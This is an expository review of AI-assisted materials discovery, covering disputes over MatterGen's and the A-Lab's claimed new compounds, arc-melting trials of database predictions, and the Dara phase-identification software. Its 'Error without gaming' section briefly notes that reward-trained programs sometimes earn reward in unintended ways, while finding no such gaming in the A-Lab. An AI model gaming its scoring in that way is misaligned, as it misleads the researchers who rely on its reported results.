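A high probability does not rule out an ordered crystal. The network gives each formula one value, whatever structure a database predicts, and does not identify which elements would mix. Jakob and colleagues suggest using the network to decide which predictions need a fuller calculation that includes entropy. They add that an ordered model can still give a rough estimate of a disordered material's properties.

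### MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals by a different method from GNoME's. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it to undo random changes to the elements, atomic positions and unit cells of known and computed crystals. It can then refine a random arrangement of atoms step by step into a plausible crystal. With further training, it can aim for a chosen property. To test this, the team set a target bulk modulus (resistance to uniform compression) of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposed compounds, TaCr₂O₆, and measured a bulk modulus within 20% of the target.

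Zeni and colleagues had taken more care over disorder than the GNoME and A-Lab teams did. In the *Peer Review File* (2025), a reviewer cited the critique of the A-Lab and objected that a compound's absence from a database was not enough to show it was new. Zeni and colleagues responded by adding almost 118,000 disordered ICSD structures to the collection they used to check for novelty. They also wrote software to recognize when an ordered crystal is a version of a disordered one. They told the reviewers that their TaCr₂O₆ was new, although its tantalum and chromium were disordered. Another reviewer noted that the three other compounds the team had tried to make did not form.

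The MatterGen team missed a closely related compound when checking for novelty, although its structure was in the collection they used. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, points out that chemists reported this compound, a disordered tantalum chromium oxide (TaCrO₄), in 1971 and published its structure in 1972. It has the structure of rutile, a common form of titanium dioxide, with tantalum and chromium sharing the metal site. The MatterGen team's product has the same structure, and its cell edges differ from the older compound's by at most 0.6%. The two descriptions look different only because one cell is turned by 90°.

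However, TaCrO₄ has equal numbers of tantalum and chromium atoms, while TaCr₂O₆ has twice as many chromium atoms as tantalum atoms. Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported the second ratio, but describes it as another point in a known solid solution, which runs from pure CrO₂ to about 65% tantalum. The claim in the article's subtitle that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset" is too strong, because the model generated an ordered crystal at an unreported composition, even though the experiment produced a disordered member of a known series.

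Juelsholt also disputes how much chromium entered the crystal. The team's refinement gave the atoms no thermal motion, which is physically impossible. Thermal motion and site occupancy both affect the peak heights, so an error in one distorts the estimate of the other. With realistic thermal motion, the same diffraction data gave Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ and 10% Cr₂O₃ by weight, compared with the 2% the team had found.

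The two analyses imply similar overall ratios of 1.8 and 2.1 chromium atoms per tantalum atom, so measuring the sample's average composition would hardly settle which is right. The new composition, Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, is somewhat easier to explain chemically. If tantalum has its usual charge of 5+, about a quarter of the chromium must be in the uncommon 4+ state, compared with half in TaCr₂O₆. Juelsholt cautions that the new composition could also be wrong, because the fit needed a correction that depends on unpublished details of the instrument, and recommends remeasuring the sample.

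Juelsholt did not contact the MatterGen team before publishing, so the team's account of the disorder comes from the 2025 paper and its peer review. Among MatterGen's other published structures, the only previously reported compounds Juelsholt found were some iron-based oxides, which the team had already described as probable ordered versions of disordered rock salts.

### Seven of sixteen oxides

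In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues at the Paris company Altrove and the Technical University of Munich tried to identify which predicted compounds chemists could make. They trained two networks, one using formulas and the other structures, to distinguish Materials Project compounds that chemists had made from those labelled "theoretical", then averaged the networks' rankings. Among compounds set aside for testing, chemists had made 76% of those the combined model judged synthesizable, compared with 53% for a simple rule that accepted anything within 50 meV/atom of the hull.

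The team scored 4.4 million structures from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria, another large database of DFT energies. It narrowed these to about 500 high-scoring oxides, then used a language model with web search and expert judgement to remove compounds that chemists had probably already made or that had unrealistic charges. It tried to make 24 of the remaining 80. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, which left 16 to measure. Seven of the 16 contained the target (44%, or 29% of all 24 attempts). Two more had the target's composition, but it was unclear whether they had its structure.

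Six of the seven were already known. For five of them, Prein and colleagues found that a similar or nearly identical structure was already on record, mostly in the ICSD. The sixth, Nd₃BTeO₉, was a GNoME prediction that formed almost pure, but a 2023 paper had already reported making it. The only new structure was a form of Y₂MnFeO₆, which made up 3.3% of a sample that also contained two known forms of the same compound. That sample would have counted as a failure under the A-Lab's 50% threshold.

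The selection method may partly explain why so few of the compounds were new. The score favours entries that resemble compounds chemists have made, and the closest matches include known compounds that the database mislabels as theoretical. Prein and colleagues acknowledge that most of their successes had the same structures as other known compounds and that they need a better way to screen out earlier work.

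The team had also tried nine candidates chosen by formula alone, and none formed. The formula-only score tended to favour complicated orderings of similar metals, as in ScTa₅Nb₆Tc₁₂, which they say are rarely achievable because of entropy.

### Thirty-four compounds from three databases

The most direct test of the databases came from the University of Florida in November 2026. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 three-element compounds that were on or near the hull in at least one of the OQMD, the Materials Project and Alexandria. They drew the targets from three lists, each based on a rough idea of what might make a compound more likely to form.

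| List | How the team chose the targets | Targets | Formed as an ordered crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near the Materials Project or OQMD hull, with no known compound of the same three elements | 10 | 0 |
| B | On the OQMD hull, with exactly one known compound of the three elements | 16 | 3 |
| C | On an Alexandria hull, with a disorder probability below 0.2 | 8 | 5 |

Jakob and colleagues' network calculates the disorder probability. All the targets also had to suit arc melting and use elements the laboratory had in stock, so the results do not give a success rate for the databases as a whole.

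In arc melting, an electric arc fuses pieces of the pure elements into a small button. The team melted each button three to five times under argon, for 15 to 30 seconds each time, and turned it over between melts. It made 59 buttons, repeating some compositions to correct weighing errors or reduce evaporation. It later annealed eight samples by heating them at 1,000 °C for a week, then cooled them in water.

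The team identified the products by powder X-ray diffraction, first by hand and then with software that compared each pattern with a set of known and predicted phases. Unlike the A-Lab's list, this set included a disordered version of every ordered structure. The team also refined ordered and disordered models against the same data. It counted a target as formed if the largest phase in the sample had the right composition and an ordered structure.

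| Outcome | Targets |
|---|---|
| Ordered structure on the hull of at least one database | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same composition | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another solid solution | 1 |
| Mixture of other phases | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, products unidentified | 4 |

### Eight ordered compounds, three of them new

Eight targets formed as ordered crystals, but a more thorough literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of them and had listed the composition of a fourth.

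| Compound | What formed | Earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| ZrPt₅Si | Predicted structure, 97% by weight | None found |
| TiPt₅Si | Predicted structure, 91% | None found |
| GdPt₂Ge | Alexandria's predicted structure, 94% | None found |
| YAl₃Cu₂ | Predicted structure, with partial mixing | Same structure type known for YAl₂Cu₃ |
| YCoSi₃ | Structure 8 meV/atom above the predicted one | Composition listed in 1974, without a structure |
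| YSnCu | Predicted structure, 90% | Known compound |
| ScCrC₂ | Predicted structure, about 95% | Known compound |
| YCoSi | Structure 32 meV/atom above the predicted one, 75% | Known compound and structure |

Only three of the 34 targets (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, or 9%) met the team's strict rule, which requires both the predicted order and no earlier report. The team reported the first structure for YCoSi₃, but it was not the predicted one.

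Two of these classifications depend on details of the rule. GdPt₂Ge counts as a success because the structure that formed is the lowest in energy in Alexandria, although the OQMD, from which the team had selected the compound, predicted a different one. YAl₃Cu₂ is a near miss. Its aluminium and copper were partly ordered, at 0.7 on a scale from 0 for random mixing to 1 for the predicted order, and a fully random model fitted clearly worse. Its exact composition had not been reported before, but the team did not count it as new because the same structure type was already known for these three elements.

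List C had the highest rate of ordered products, but all three known compounds came from it, as did YCoSi₃ and YAl₃Cu₂. The three new compounds came from List B. Screening for order thus helped find compounds that form, but in this small sample most of them were related to earlier work.

### Disordered products and the effect of cooling

Hf₂MoIr is a clear example of a disordered product. In the structure predicted in the OQMD, molybdenum and iridium occupy separate sites, which would produce a superlattice peak at 23.6°. X-rays easily distinguish the two metals because iridium has 35 more electrons, yet the peak was absent. Hafnium was partly ordered, and the other two metals shared their sites at random.

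For three of the ten targets in the disordered group, the data could not rule out the predicted structure. Two contain iron and cobalt, and X-rays can barely detect whether those atoms are ordered. For the third, Al₂MnAu₆, the predicted structure and a version with aluminium and manganese mixed fitted the data equally well. If all three were ordered, 11 of the 34 targets would have formed. Order seems unlikely in the iron–cobalt compounds, because the OQMD places them only 3 to 7 meV/atom below the hull, which is small compared with the effect of mixing entropy at high temperature.

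Arc melting favours disorder, because a sample that cools quickly can keep the random arrangement of atoms it had when hot. Annealing gives the atoms time to rearrange, but the team annealed only three of the ten disordered products. Hf₂MoIr and Sc₃Pd₂Cu still lacked the predicted order after a week at 1,000 °C, and the result for Sc₂PdCu was inconclusive. The predicted order in those first two compounds might be stable only at lower temperatures, where atoms move slowly.

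The team did not anneal any of the 15 samples that contained mixtures of other phases or unidentified products. Some compounds form only when a solid that has already crystallized reacts with the remaining liquid, and fast cooling can interrupt that reaction. Annealing raised the proportions of TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, but the team had identified both before annealing. The failed targets did not form by a quick and inexpensive method, but some might still form with longer heating or by another route.

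### Disagreement between the databases

Some targets may have failed because their computed energies were wrong or because the database was missing a competing phase. Of the 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. The OQMD listed Ti₂Pt₈Si as stable, 5 meV/atom below the hull, while Alexandria placed it 90 meV/atom above. Di Gianluca and colleagues conclude that at least one value must be wrong, since both databases compared the compound with the same competing phases. The synthesis produced a platinum-rich alloy and a phase with the structure of TiPt₅Si instead of Ti₂Pt₈Si, as Alexandria's higher energy would suggest.

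A compound calculated to lie above the hull can still form, as ScCrC₂ did. It was 10 meV/atom below the hull in the OQMD, but about 26 meV/atom above it in the Materials Project and in Alexandria's standard PBE calculations. Chemists had already made it, and the Florida team's sample was about 95% pure. The team had selected it from a version of Alexandria calculated with another functional, PBEsol, in which it was on the hull.

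### Three filters for choosing targets

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that three conditions separated the targets that formed from those that did not:

- a disorder probability below 0.2
- an energy below the OQMD hull
- at least one structure below a hull that is dynamically stable

A crystal is dynamically unstable if some pattern of small atomic movements lowers its energy, so that the atoms would shift into another arrangement. The team tested this with MatterSim, a machine-learning model of the forces between atoms, which is much faster than DFT. For eight of the 34 targets, every structure below a hull was unstable, and none of those targets formed. The test also helps explain YCoSi₃, because its predicted structure was unstable and the one that formed was stable. It did not help explain YCoSi, for which both structures were stable.

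Eight of the 11 targets that met all three conditions formed, and none of the other 23 did. If meeting the conditions had no bearing on whether a target formed, the chance of all eight being among those 11 would be about one in 110,000.

That calculation would be strong evidence if the team had fixed the filters in advance, but it found and judged the combination using the same data. The 0.2 cut-off is less arbitrary because the team had already used it to choose List C. But ZrPt₅Si, one of the three new compounds, has a probability that rounds to 0.20, so a slightly stricter cut-off would have excluded it. The results are also not fully independent, since TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si are chemically similar.

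The separation between selected and rejected targets also depends on how the team classified the three uncertain targets. All three have disorder probabilities above 0.5, so if they were ordered, three of the 23 rejected targets would have formed. The disorder network was also trained on the ICSD, which may have included some of the known compounds that formed. Without the three known compounds, five of the eight remaining selected targets formed, which is still well above none of the 23 rejected targets.

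A fresh test would apply the filters to new compositions before anyone made them, and include some targets that the filters rejected for comparison. Di Gianluca and colleagues call for researchers to test many more compounds, especially compositions that chemists have never examined, and to publish the failures.

If the filters are reliable, they would remove most of GNoME's list. Jakob and colleagues estimated a disorder probability above 0.5 for 84% of its entries, so at most 16%, or about 89,000, could pass the 0.2 cut-off, and the other two filters would reduce that number further. The remaining entries could still be useful, but the network's predictions are least certain for formulas as unfamiliar as GNoME's, and the Florida team did not take its targets from DeepMind's release.

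### Why success rates differ between trials

In earlier trials, the share of predicted compounds that formed ranged from none to almost all. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe four trials in which researchers calculated their own hulls. In 2015, Gautier and colleagues searched for compounds of three elements in equal proportions with 18 outer electrons per formula, a family whose stability chemists understand well. They made 15 of the 16 they attempted, all in the predicted ordered structures. In 2016, Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides, and none formed.

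In 2024, Montoya and colleagues investigated six oxide systems, where a system means every combination of a given set of elements. They found new compounds in one system, but not the ones they had predicted. In 2025, Walters and colleagues tried to substitute other metals into Na₄TiP₂O₉ and obtained only one of the substitutions they had predicted to lie near the hull.

| Trial | Result | What counts as a success |
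|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 15 of 16 compounds | Predicted ordered structure, composition unreported |
| Narayan and colleagues | 0 of 15 compounds | Candidate forms |
| Montoya and colleagues | 1 of 6 systems | Any new compound in the system |
| Zeni and colleagues | 1 of 4 compounds | Disordered version accepted |
| Prein and colleagues | 7 of 16 measured samples | Target detected, even if already known or a minor phase |
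| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 3 of 34 compounds | Predicted ordered structure, compound unreported |

These rates measure different things. Montoya and colleagues counted systems, and a system can contain several compounds. Prein and colleagues left out the eight samples they could not measure. Under the Florida team's rule they would have no successes, because their one new structure was a minor phase. The Florida team's own rate would rise from 9% to 24% if it included known compounds and competing ordered structures.

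The choice of targets also strongly affects how often predicted compounds form. Gautier and colleagues searched 483 compositions, 400 of them unreported, and picked targets with large computed stability margins. Their six purest products were at least 130 meV/atom below the hull, about five times the typical margin of the eight Florida targets that formed. An error of 20 or 30 meV/atom could have changed many of the Florida predictions, but not these six.

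Gautier and colleagues' results are a partial outside check on the disorder filter. Ten of their 15 products have a disorder probability below 0.2, which fits the Florida pattern. But the other five also formed ordered structures, so the filter would have rejected a third of the successes. The trial had only one failure, too few to measure how well the filter excludes compounds that do not form.

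Narayan and colleagues chose sulfide and selenide systems with no known compound of all three elements, as the Florida team did for List A. The two teams made 25 attempts in such systems, and no target formed as an ordered crystal. One possible reason is that chemists had already tried these combinations and published nothing because no compound formed. Disorder is another possible reason for the List A results, since nine of the ten targets had a disorder probability above 0.5.

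## 2023 to 2026: checking an automated laboratory's own verdicts

Each of those trials required a decision about what had formed. In the A-Lab, software made most of these decisions and used them to choose later experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, regards physical laboratories as better grounded than software-only systems, because a reaction proceeds or fails and a film has a conductivity that someone can measure. But while a conductivity meter measures the quantity the researcher wants to know, a diffractometer records a row of peaks, from which a person or program must infer whether the intended reaction took place. The A-Lab's powders and X-ray counts were real, but its conclusions depended on the explanations available to its software.

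### Four judgments in the 2023 loop

The A-Lab's results depended on four kinds of judgment. The team judged whether the targets were new when it screened them, and software made most of the other three judgments during the experiments.

| Judgment | Signal behind it | What could make it wrong | A check independent of that signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target formed | Best match among the phases on the software's list | The true product is not on the list, or has almost the same pattern as the target | Composition of single grains; neutron or electron diffraction |
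| The target is over 50% of the sample | Weight fractions from the refinement | The model omits a phase, or part of the sample is glass | A second scan with a weighed amount of a known crystal mixed in |
| The compound is new | No match in the databases and publications searched | The earlier report uses another formula, or lies outside the collection | A search by elements and structure in the ICSD and the journals |
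| Two phases react to form a third | Phases identified before and after heating | The software misidentifies any of the three | Heating only those two phases and measuring them as they react |

A standard way to check the 50% rule is to add a known crystal to the sample. Suppose the refinement reports 60% target. A chemist mixes 80 mg of the sample with 20 mg of the known crystal and scans it again. If the refinement now gives the known crystal as 25% of the total, the model accounts for only 80 mg of the 100 mg. The other 20 mg must be glass or a phase that the model omits. The sample therefore contains 60 mg of modelled crystal, of which 36 mg is target, so the true share is 36 out of 80, or 45%. That is below 50%, so the A-Lab would have stopped work on this target when it should have continued.

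The judgments about formation, yield and reactions all relied on the same phase identification. If it is wrong, all three can be wrong, so their agreement is not extra evidence.

### Why a better fit cannot reveal a missing candidate

If C is the set of models that the software can consider, a search for the lowest R_wp returns

$$\hat{m} = \arg\min_{m \in C} R_{wp}(m)$$

The search only compares candidates with each other, so some model in C will always rank best, even if the true one is missing. In that case, a more powerful optimizer would only find a lower R_wp for a wrong model.

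The size of the remaining misfit gives a warning only sometimes. If the missing phase has peaks of its own, the model will leave some measured peaks unexplained. A person looking at the plot would probably notice them, but a single number may not distinguish them from harmless errors. For example, suppose a model misses a peak 100 counts high on a background of 100. With the usual weights, this adds as much to R_wp as a 7% error in a peak of 10,000 counts that covers the same number of steps. The 7% error might come from grains lying flat in the holder, while the small peak might belong to an impurity or show that the model has the wrong symmetry.

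Leeman and colleagues argue that how much a weak peak matters depends on the question. If someone claims that two metals are ordered, the absence of one weak peak can disprove the claim. A peak of the same size from an impurity might mean only that the recipe needs a small adjustment. They conclude that no value of R_wp alone can show that a model is even approximately correct.

If the missing phase has nearly the same pattern as the target, there may be no warning. The ordered and disordered lead-tin-antimony pyrochlores are an example. Whichever one is on the software's list will fit well and leave almost nothing unexplained. The ambiguity shows only if the software tries both.

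### How a wrong identification can affect later experiments

ARROWS3, the algorithm that chose the A-Lab's follow-up recipes, kept a record of which pairs of phases had reacted and what they formed. If the software misidentified an intermediate, the record would contain a reaction that had not happened. The algorithm would then calculate the remaining driving force from the wrong compound's energy, and might avoid a good recipe or favour a poor one. Because targets shared the record, an error on one could affect another.

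Some of these errors would be hard for the A-Lab to correct by itself. It used its record of reactions to skip experiments whose outcomes it predicted from that record, so those experiments could not reveal errors in it. It is unknown how often this happened. The 2026 correction describes a new analysis of the reported successes, but not of the 88 recorded reactions.

A simulation gives some idea of how far a consistent error can mislead a laboratory. Liang and Liu (2026), in *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery*, studied programs that repeatedly choose which material or protein to test next. In the materials version, they swapped measured values between pairs of records so that some cobalt compounds received the values of better candidates. Every number in the archive was still a genuine measurement, and the overall distribution was unchanged, so a check of the values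 alone would have found nothing. If m of the n cobalt records receive values that are higher by Δ on average, the apparent average for cobalt rises by

$$\delta = \frac{m}{n}\,\Delta$$

The program then chose 41 to 50 cobalt compounds in 250 selections, depending on the model, compared with about six expected by chance. When Liang and Liu made the same number of swaps at random, the program chose almost none, so the consistency of the errors mattered much more than their number.

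The simulation is only an analogy for the A-Lab, because Liang and Liu swapped records rather than simulating misread diffraction patterns. ARROWS3 also follows rules about reactions, whereas their programs learned from the measured values. But mistaking disordered oxides for ordered targets is a consistent error too. The A-Lab was more exposed to such an error in one respect, because the same software would also have interpreted the next sample. In the simulation, each new test returned a true value, which eventually limited the false lead.

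### Error without gaming

Incomplete candidate lists and similar diffraction patterns are enough to explain the errors that the critics found. There is no evidence that the software exploited its scoring or that the team deliberately misreported its results. Programs trained by reward sometimes earn it in ways their developers did not intend, and a refinement can lower R_wp without finding the right structure. But the A-Lab's refinement agent received no reward for reporting a target or a high yield, and it did not choose which phases to fit. People decided how to build the candidate lists, set the 50% threshold and chose to accept disordered versions of a target. Szymanski and colleagues disclosed these choices in their paper.

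Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, offer a useful way to describe what was missing. Their review, published in November, covers AI systems that run physical experiments, and it separates three questions that a single success rate can blur:

- Did the laboratory carry out the experiment it intended?
- Did the result change a belief or the choice of the next experiment?
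- Do the records support the claim?

The A-Lab did well on the first, with a fault rate of about 4%, and ARROWS3 was a working solution to the second, but the dispute was about the third.

Xu and colleagues argue that scientific claims from such systems need independent confirmatory tests. They compare 28 systems and distinguish confirmation by a different kind of physical measurement from a repeat of the same test. The distinction applies to the A-Lab, where making a compound again and reading its pattern with the same software would show that the recipe is reproducible but would probably repeat any misidentification. Xu and colleagues also point out that a scripted laboratory with little ability to adapt can produce strong evidence if it validates its measurements well.

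### Dara: a search that returns several answers

In October 2025, Ceder's group at Berkeley described Dara (Data-driven Automated Rietveld Analysis), a new program for identifying phases (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025, *Dara*). Several combinations of phases can fit the same pattern, so they designed it to find all the good combinations and show them to the user. The 2023 software kept only the one with the highest confidence.

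Dara first collects the known inorganic structures that contain only elements that could be in the sample. It removes duplicates and discards any phase that the Materials Project places more than 100 meV/atom above the hull. It keeps phases with no Materials Project entry, so most disordered phases should remain after this step.

Dara then compares each phase's peaks with the measured ones and calculates a score:

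$$\text{score} = \frac{I_{\text{matched}} + I_{\text{wrong}} - 0.1\,I_{\text{missing}} - 0.5\,I_{\text{extra}}}{I_{\text{total}}}$$

Each I is a sum of peak intensities. "Matched" peaks agree in position and roughly in height between the data and the phase's calculated pattern, and "wrong" peaks agree in position but differ in height by more than a factor of five. "Missing" peaks are only in the data, and "extra" peaks are only in the calculated pattern. The total is the sum over all measured peaks.

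If an ordered model predicts a superlattice peak that the sample lacks, that peak incurs the larger penalty for extra peaks, but the effect is small. Such a peak with 4% of the total intensity would lower the score by only 0.02. The score is also insensitive to moderate differences in height. For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, one peak should reach 59% of the strongest peak's height if the metals are ordered and 33% if they are disordered. A sample peak with exactly the disordered height would still count as matched to the ordered model.

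Dara uses the score only to choose which phases get a full Rietveld refinement. It refines each promising phase on its own, then finds the peaks that the phase doesn't explain. It scores the other phases against those peaks, adds one of the best and refines the pair. Repeating this gives a branching tree of combinations. Dara stops extending a branch when another phase improves the background-corrected fit by less than a threshold (2% by default), or when the branch reaches five phases. It lets each cell edge change by at most 1%, compared with up to 10% in the 2023 software, so it is much less able to make the wrong crystal fit by stretching its cell.

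Many phases have almost identical patterns, and refining every combination would waste time, so Dara groups similar phases and continues the search with one from each group, preferring a phase that fits well with little change to its unit cell. It keeps the others as alternatives. At the end, it discards the combinations that fit clearly worse, ranks the rest and groups them by structure and composition.

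One of Fei and colleagues' samples shows why this is useful. It contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, and Dara found four solutions with R_wp between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main phases, but the third phase could be silicon dioxide, a sodium cobalt oxide or a member of either of two other families. Any of these would account for the same peak near 36.5°. A program that returned only the solution with the lowest R_wp would have reported just one of them, based on a difference of about a tenth of a percentage point. Cobalt also fluoresces under the usual copper X-rays and raises the background, which probably helped to lower all four R_wp values.

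### How well Dara performed

Fei and colleagues tested Dara against Jade, a widely used commercial program. For the first test, they made 20 mixtures, each of two or three commercial powders in known amounts, and scanned each mixture once for two minutes and once for eight. They counted a result as correct if it listed every ingredient and nothing else. For the second, they used 20 products of reactions carried out in the A-Lab and counted the patterns in which the analysis explained every peak.

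| Test | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures, two-minute scans: all phases correct | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | – |
| Known mixtures, eight-minute scans: all phases correct | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | – |
| Reaction products: all peaks explained | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

The first test is the stronger one because the right answers came from weighing the ingredients, independently of diffraction. But it was fairly easy, because the ingredients were pure crystalline powders and the team had checked that suitable reference structures existed. Getting all 20 results right is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 14%.

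The second test is closer to the A-Lab's real work, but nobody knew the right answers. The human expert used Dara's suggestions when preparing the reference analysis, so the two analyses were not independent. An analysis can also explain every peak without identifying every phase correctly, as the sample with four solutions shows. Fei and colleagues conclude that Dara can match a human in identifying phases. The test supports the narrower conclusion that Dara left peaks unexplained in only one more pattern than an expert who had its help.

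That pattern came from a reaction of iron oxide with yttrium oxide. Dara selected the wrong polymorph of Y₂O₃, which lacks a peak near 20°. The main product, YFeO₃, has a minor peak at the same angle, so Dara attributed the measured peak to it. In four other patterns, Dara and the expert failed in the same way, possibly because the samples contained phases that no database includes.

### Disorder, and what Dara leaves to people

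Dara can identify a disordered phase if the database has a reference structure for it or a close relative. In one reaction of chromium and manganese oxides, two known spinels with cell edges of 8.435 and 8.479 Å both matched. The refined edge was 8.454 Å, which suggested a composition between them, possibly the one-to-one ratio of manganese to chromium in the ingredients. Dara does not adjust the share of each element on a site, so it cannot measure the disorder. It also does not generate disordered versions of ordered structures. It failed to identify a family of disordered lithium-manganese-titanium oxides, which battery researchers have studied extensively, because the ICSD had no reference structure for them.

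This gap matters for predicted compounds because the ICSD lacks many disordered materials. A laboratory could fill part of the gap by generating a disordered version of each predicted structure and adding that version to the list, as Di Gianluca and colleagues did for their alloys.

To check for a predicted compound with Dara, Fei and colleagues have the user add its computed structure to the known ones. Dara then reports which structures fit the sample's diffraction pattern. If a known phase fits as well as the prediction, they advise looking for other evidence, such as the sample's elemental composition. This procedure would have exposed many of the ambiguities in the A-Lab's 2023 results, although Fei and colleagues do not report running Dara on the 2023 patterns. Composition would not resolve all of the ambiguities, because an ordered crystal and its disordered version contain the same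 elements in the same ratio.

People also have to judge whether a solution makes chemical sense. Dara sometimes proposes metallic lithium or sodium in a powder that has been exposed to air, where those metals would have reacted. The metals' simple patterns have a few strong peaks that easily coincide with measured ones. Fei and colleagues suggest using reaction energies or a language model to remove such proposals, but leave that for future work.

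Other groups have published related tools. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes RADAR-PD, which looks for phases that could explain leftover peaks in X-ray or neutron patterns. *XMatcher* (2026) describes open software that shows which peaks each proposed phase accounts for and keeps expert verification in the process. Both should help with incomplete models, but ordered and disordered crystals still could not be told apart by the peaks they share.

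### The A-Lab's 2026 study of 1,035 reactions

In a later campaign, the A-Lab team tested only whether two powders react at a given temperature. The team described the data in July in *The Precursor Genome* and the findings in November. For *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) heated all 1,035 possible pairs of 46 common precursors to test Tammann's rule, which says that a mixture starts to react at about two-thirds of the lower of the two melting points, measured in kelvin.

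The robots could not recover 26 of the samples as powder, and the team excluded nine more because their refinements were poor. Of the remaining 1,000, only 253 (25.3%) contained a product with ions from both precursors, so the rule usually gave too low a temperature. The 35 missing samples hardly affect this conclusion, since the share would be 28% if all of them had reacted and 24% if none had.

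Dara identified the phases first, and human experts then evaluated its results. Where they disagreed with Dara, they refined the pattern by hand. In *The Precursor Genome*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) report that two experts independently rated the final fit to each scan as excellent, good with minor discrepancies, or poor, and a third settled any disagreement. A fit was poor if it missed at least one large phase or left a substantial part of the pattern unexplained. The dataset has 1,351 scans, so this procedure required at least 2,702 expert ratings.

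This is a clear improvement on the 2023 practice. The team has released the raw diffraction patterns, the fits that Dara ranked lower and the experts' ratings, so outsiders can examine the alternatives and try their own analysis. The dataset paper also acknowledges that its two structure databases cannot cover all materials, and warns users not to include poor fits in their analyses without saying so.

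The review was apparently internal, since the dataset paper credits the analysis to three of its authors, two of whom had led the development of Dara. The team measured the elements in the precursors with an electron microscope but describes no such measurements of the products. It therefore relies on diffraction to judge whether a product contains ions from both precursors, and diffraction is weak evidence when two metals have similar electron counts.

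The two papers also define a complete reaction differently. In the dataset paper, a reaction is complete if the intended product formed and no precursor was detectable. In the November paper, it is enough that 90% of the product consists of phases with ions from both precursors, or that one precursor disappears entirely. Anyone who reuses the labels would have to check which definition applies.

The November study also used the outcomes to train a model that predicts the temperature at which a reaction starts, then tested it against separate measurements of 26 reactions that researchers had followed by X-ray diffraction during heating. With 866 experiments from the literature added to the A-Lab's 1,000, the model's average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule. With the A-Lab's data alone, the error was 180 °C, worse than the rule's, which Walters and colleagues attribute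 to the smaller and less varied dataset. The test cannot verify the phases in any one sample.

### Further checks, by cost and by the error each catches

No single check would have caught every error in the 2023 results, and the cost of the checks varies widely.

| Check | Approximate cost | Error it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search beyond the ICSD | Hours of expert time per compound | A known compound counted as new | Obscure or unpublished work |
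| Known disordered phases as rivals | Minutes of computing per scan | A solid solution mistaken for an ordered target | Phases absent from the list; order that X-rays cannot detect |
| Release of raw data | Little, if the laboratory already stores its data well | None directly, but it makes re-analysis possible | Everything, if nobody looks |
| Blind known samples | Days of laboratory time per batch | A high rate of false or missed identifications | Errors with kinds of phase not in the batch |
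| Elemental analysis of single grains | Hours on an electron microscope | An element that never entered the main product | Whether the elements are ordered |
| Electron diffraction | Hours or days of specialist work | Weak signs of order in individual grains | Grains unlike the few examined |
| Neutron diffraction | A reactor or accelerator, often with a long wait | Order between elements that X-rays confuse | Order between elements that scatter neutrons alike |
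| Outside re-analysis | Days or weeks of expert time | Assumptions that the original team shared | Information that the measurement never contained |

The literature search should come first, because it can remove a target before anyone uses furnace time on it. Fitting rival phases is fast enough to do for every sample. Dara's median running time on 2,453 patterns was 89 seconds, much shorter than the A-Lab's eight-minute scan.

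Unlike diffraction, elemental analysis measures composition directly, so testing individual grains could settle whether the chromium entered the phosphate in K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃.

Neutron diffraction can detect some kinds of order that X-rays miss, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei. Leeman and colleagues cite Nord's work on phosphates that contain nickel with either cobalt or zinc. X-rays hardly distinguish these metals, but neutron diffraction showed that nickel slightly prefers the smaller of the two metal sites. Nickel scatters neutrons about four times as strongly as cobalt. The method would be less useful for the disputed tin pyrochlore, because the neutron scattering strengths of tin and antimony differ by only about 10%.

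Electron diffraction works on grains far too small for ordinary single-crystal measurements, but the specialist has to show that the chosen grains are representative of the whole powder. Leeman and colleagues suggest growing small single crystals instead and measuring them with X-rays, which usually gives much more reliable structures. This step would be difficult for an automated laboratory to add, since most powder recipes do not produce suitable crystals.

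Blind samples would measure the reliability of the whole identification process. A chemist could prepare well-studied disordered oxides, give them coded labels and put them among the laboratory's own samples. The software would receive the ordered version as its target, as it did in 2023, and the chemist would count how often it wrongly reported success. If it made no errors on about 60 samples, the chemist could say with 95% confidence that its error rate for this kind of sample is below 5%. At the A-Lab's 2023 pace of 21 samples a day, heating and scanning them would take about three days, though preparing them would take longer. Dara's known mixtures are a step towards such a test, but they did not include this difficult case.

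Outside re-analysis is slow and depends on what the laboratory releases. Anyone can refit the data from the 2026 reactions using the original files, an advantage that critics of the 2023 paper lacked. Leeman and colleagues warned that if people have to analyse every sample, a robotic laboratory may work no faster than a traditional one. A practical compromise is to run the quick checks on every sample and have people analyse only those with ambiguous fits or claims of novelty.

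*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how to word claims from such research, also calls for independent replication. A second laboratory would follow the published recipe and identify the product by its own methods, which would test the recipe, the measurement and the interpretation together. Because this would be expensive, it makes most sense for the few compounds that still appear to be new after the other checks.
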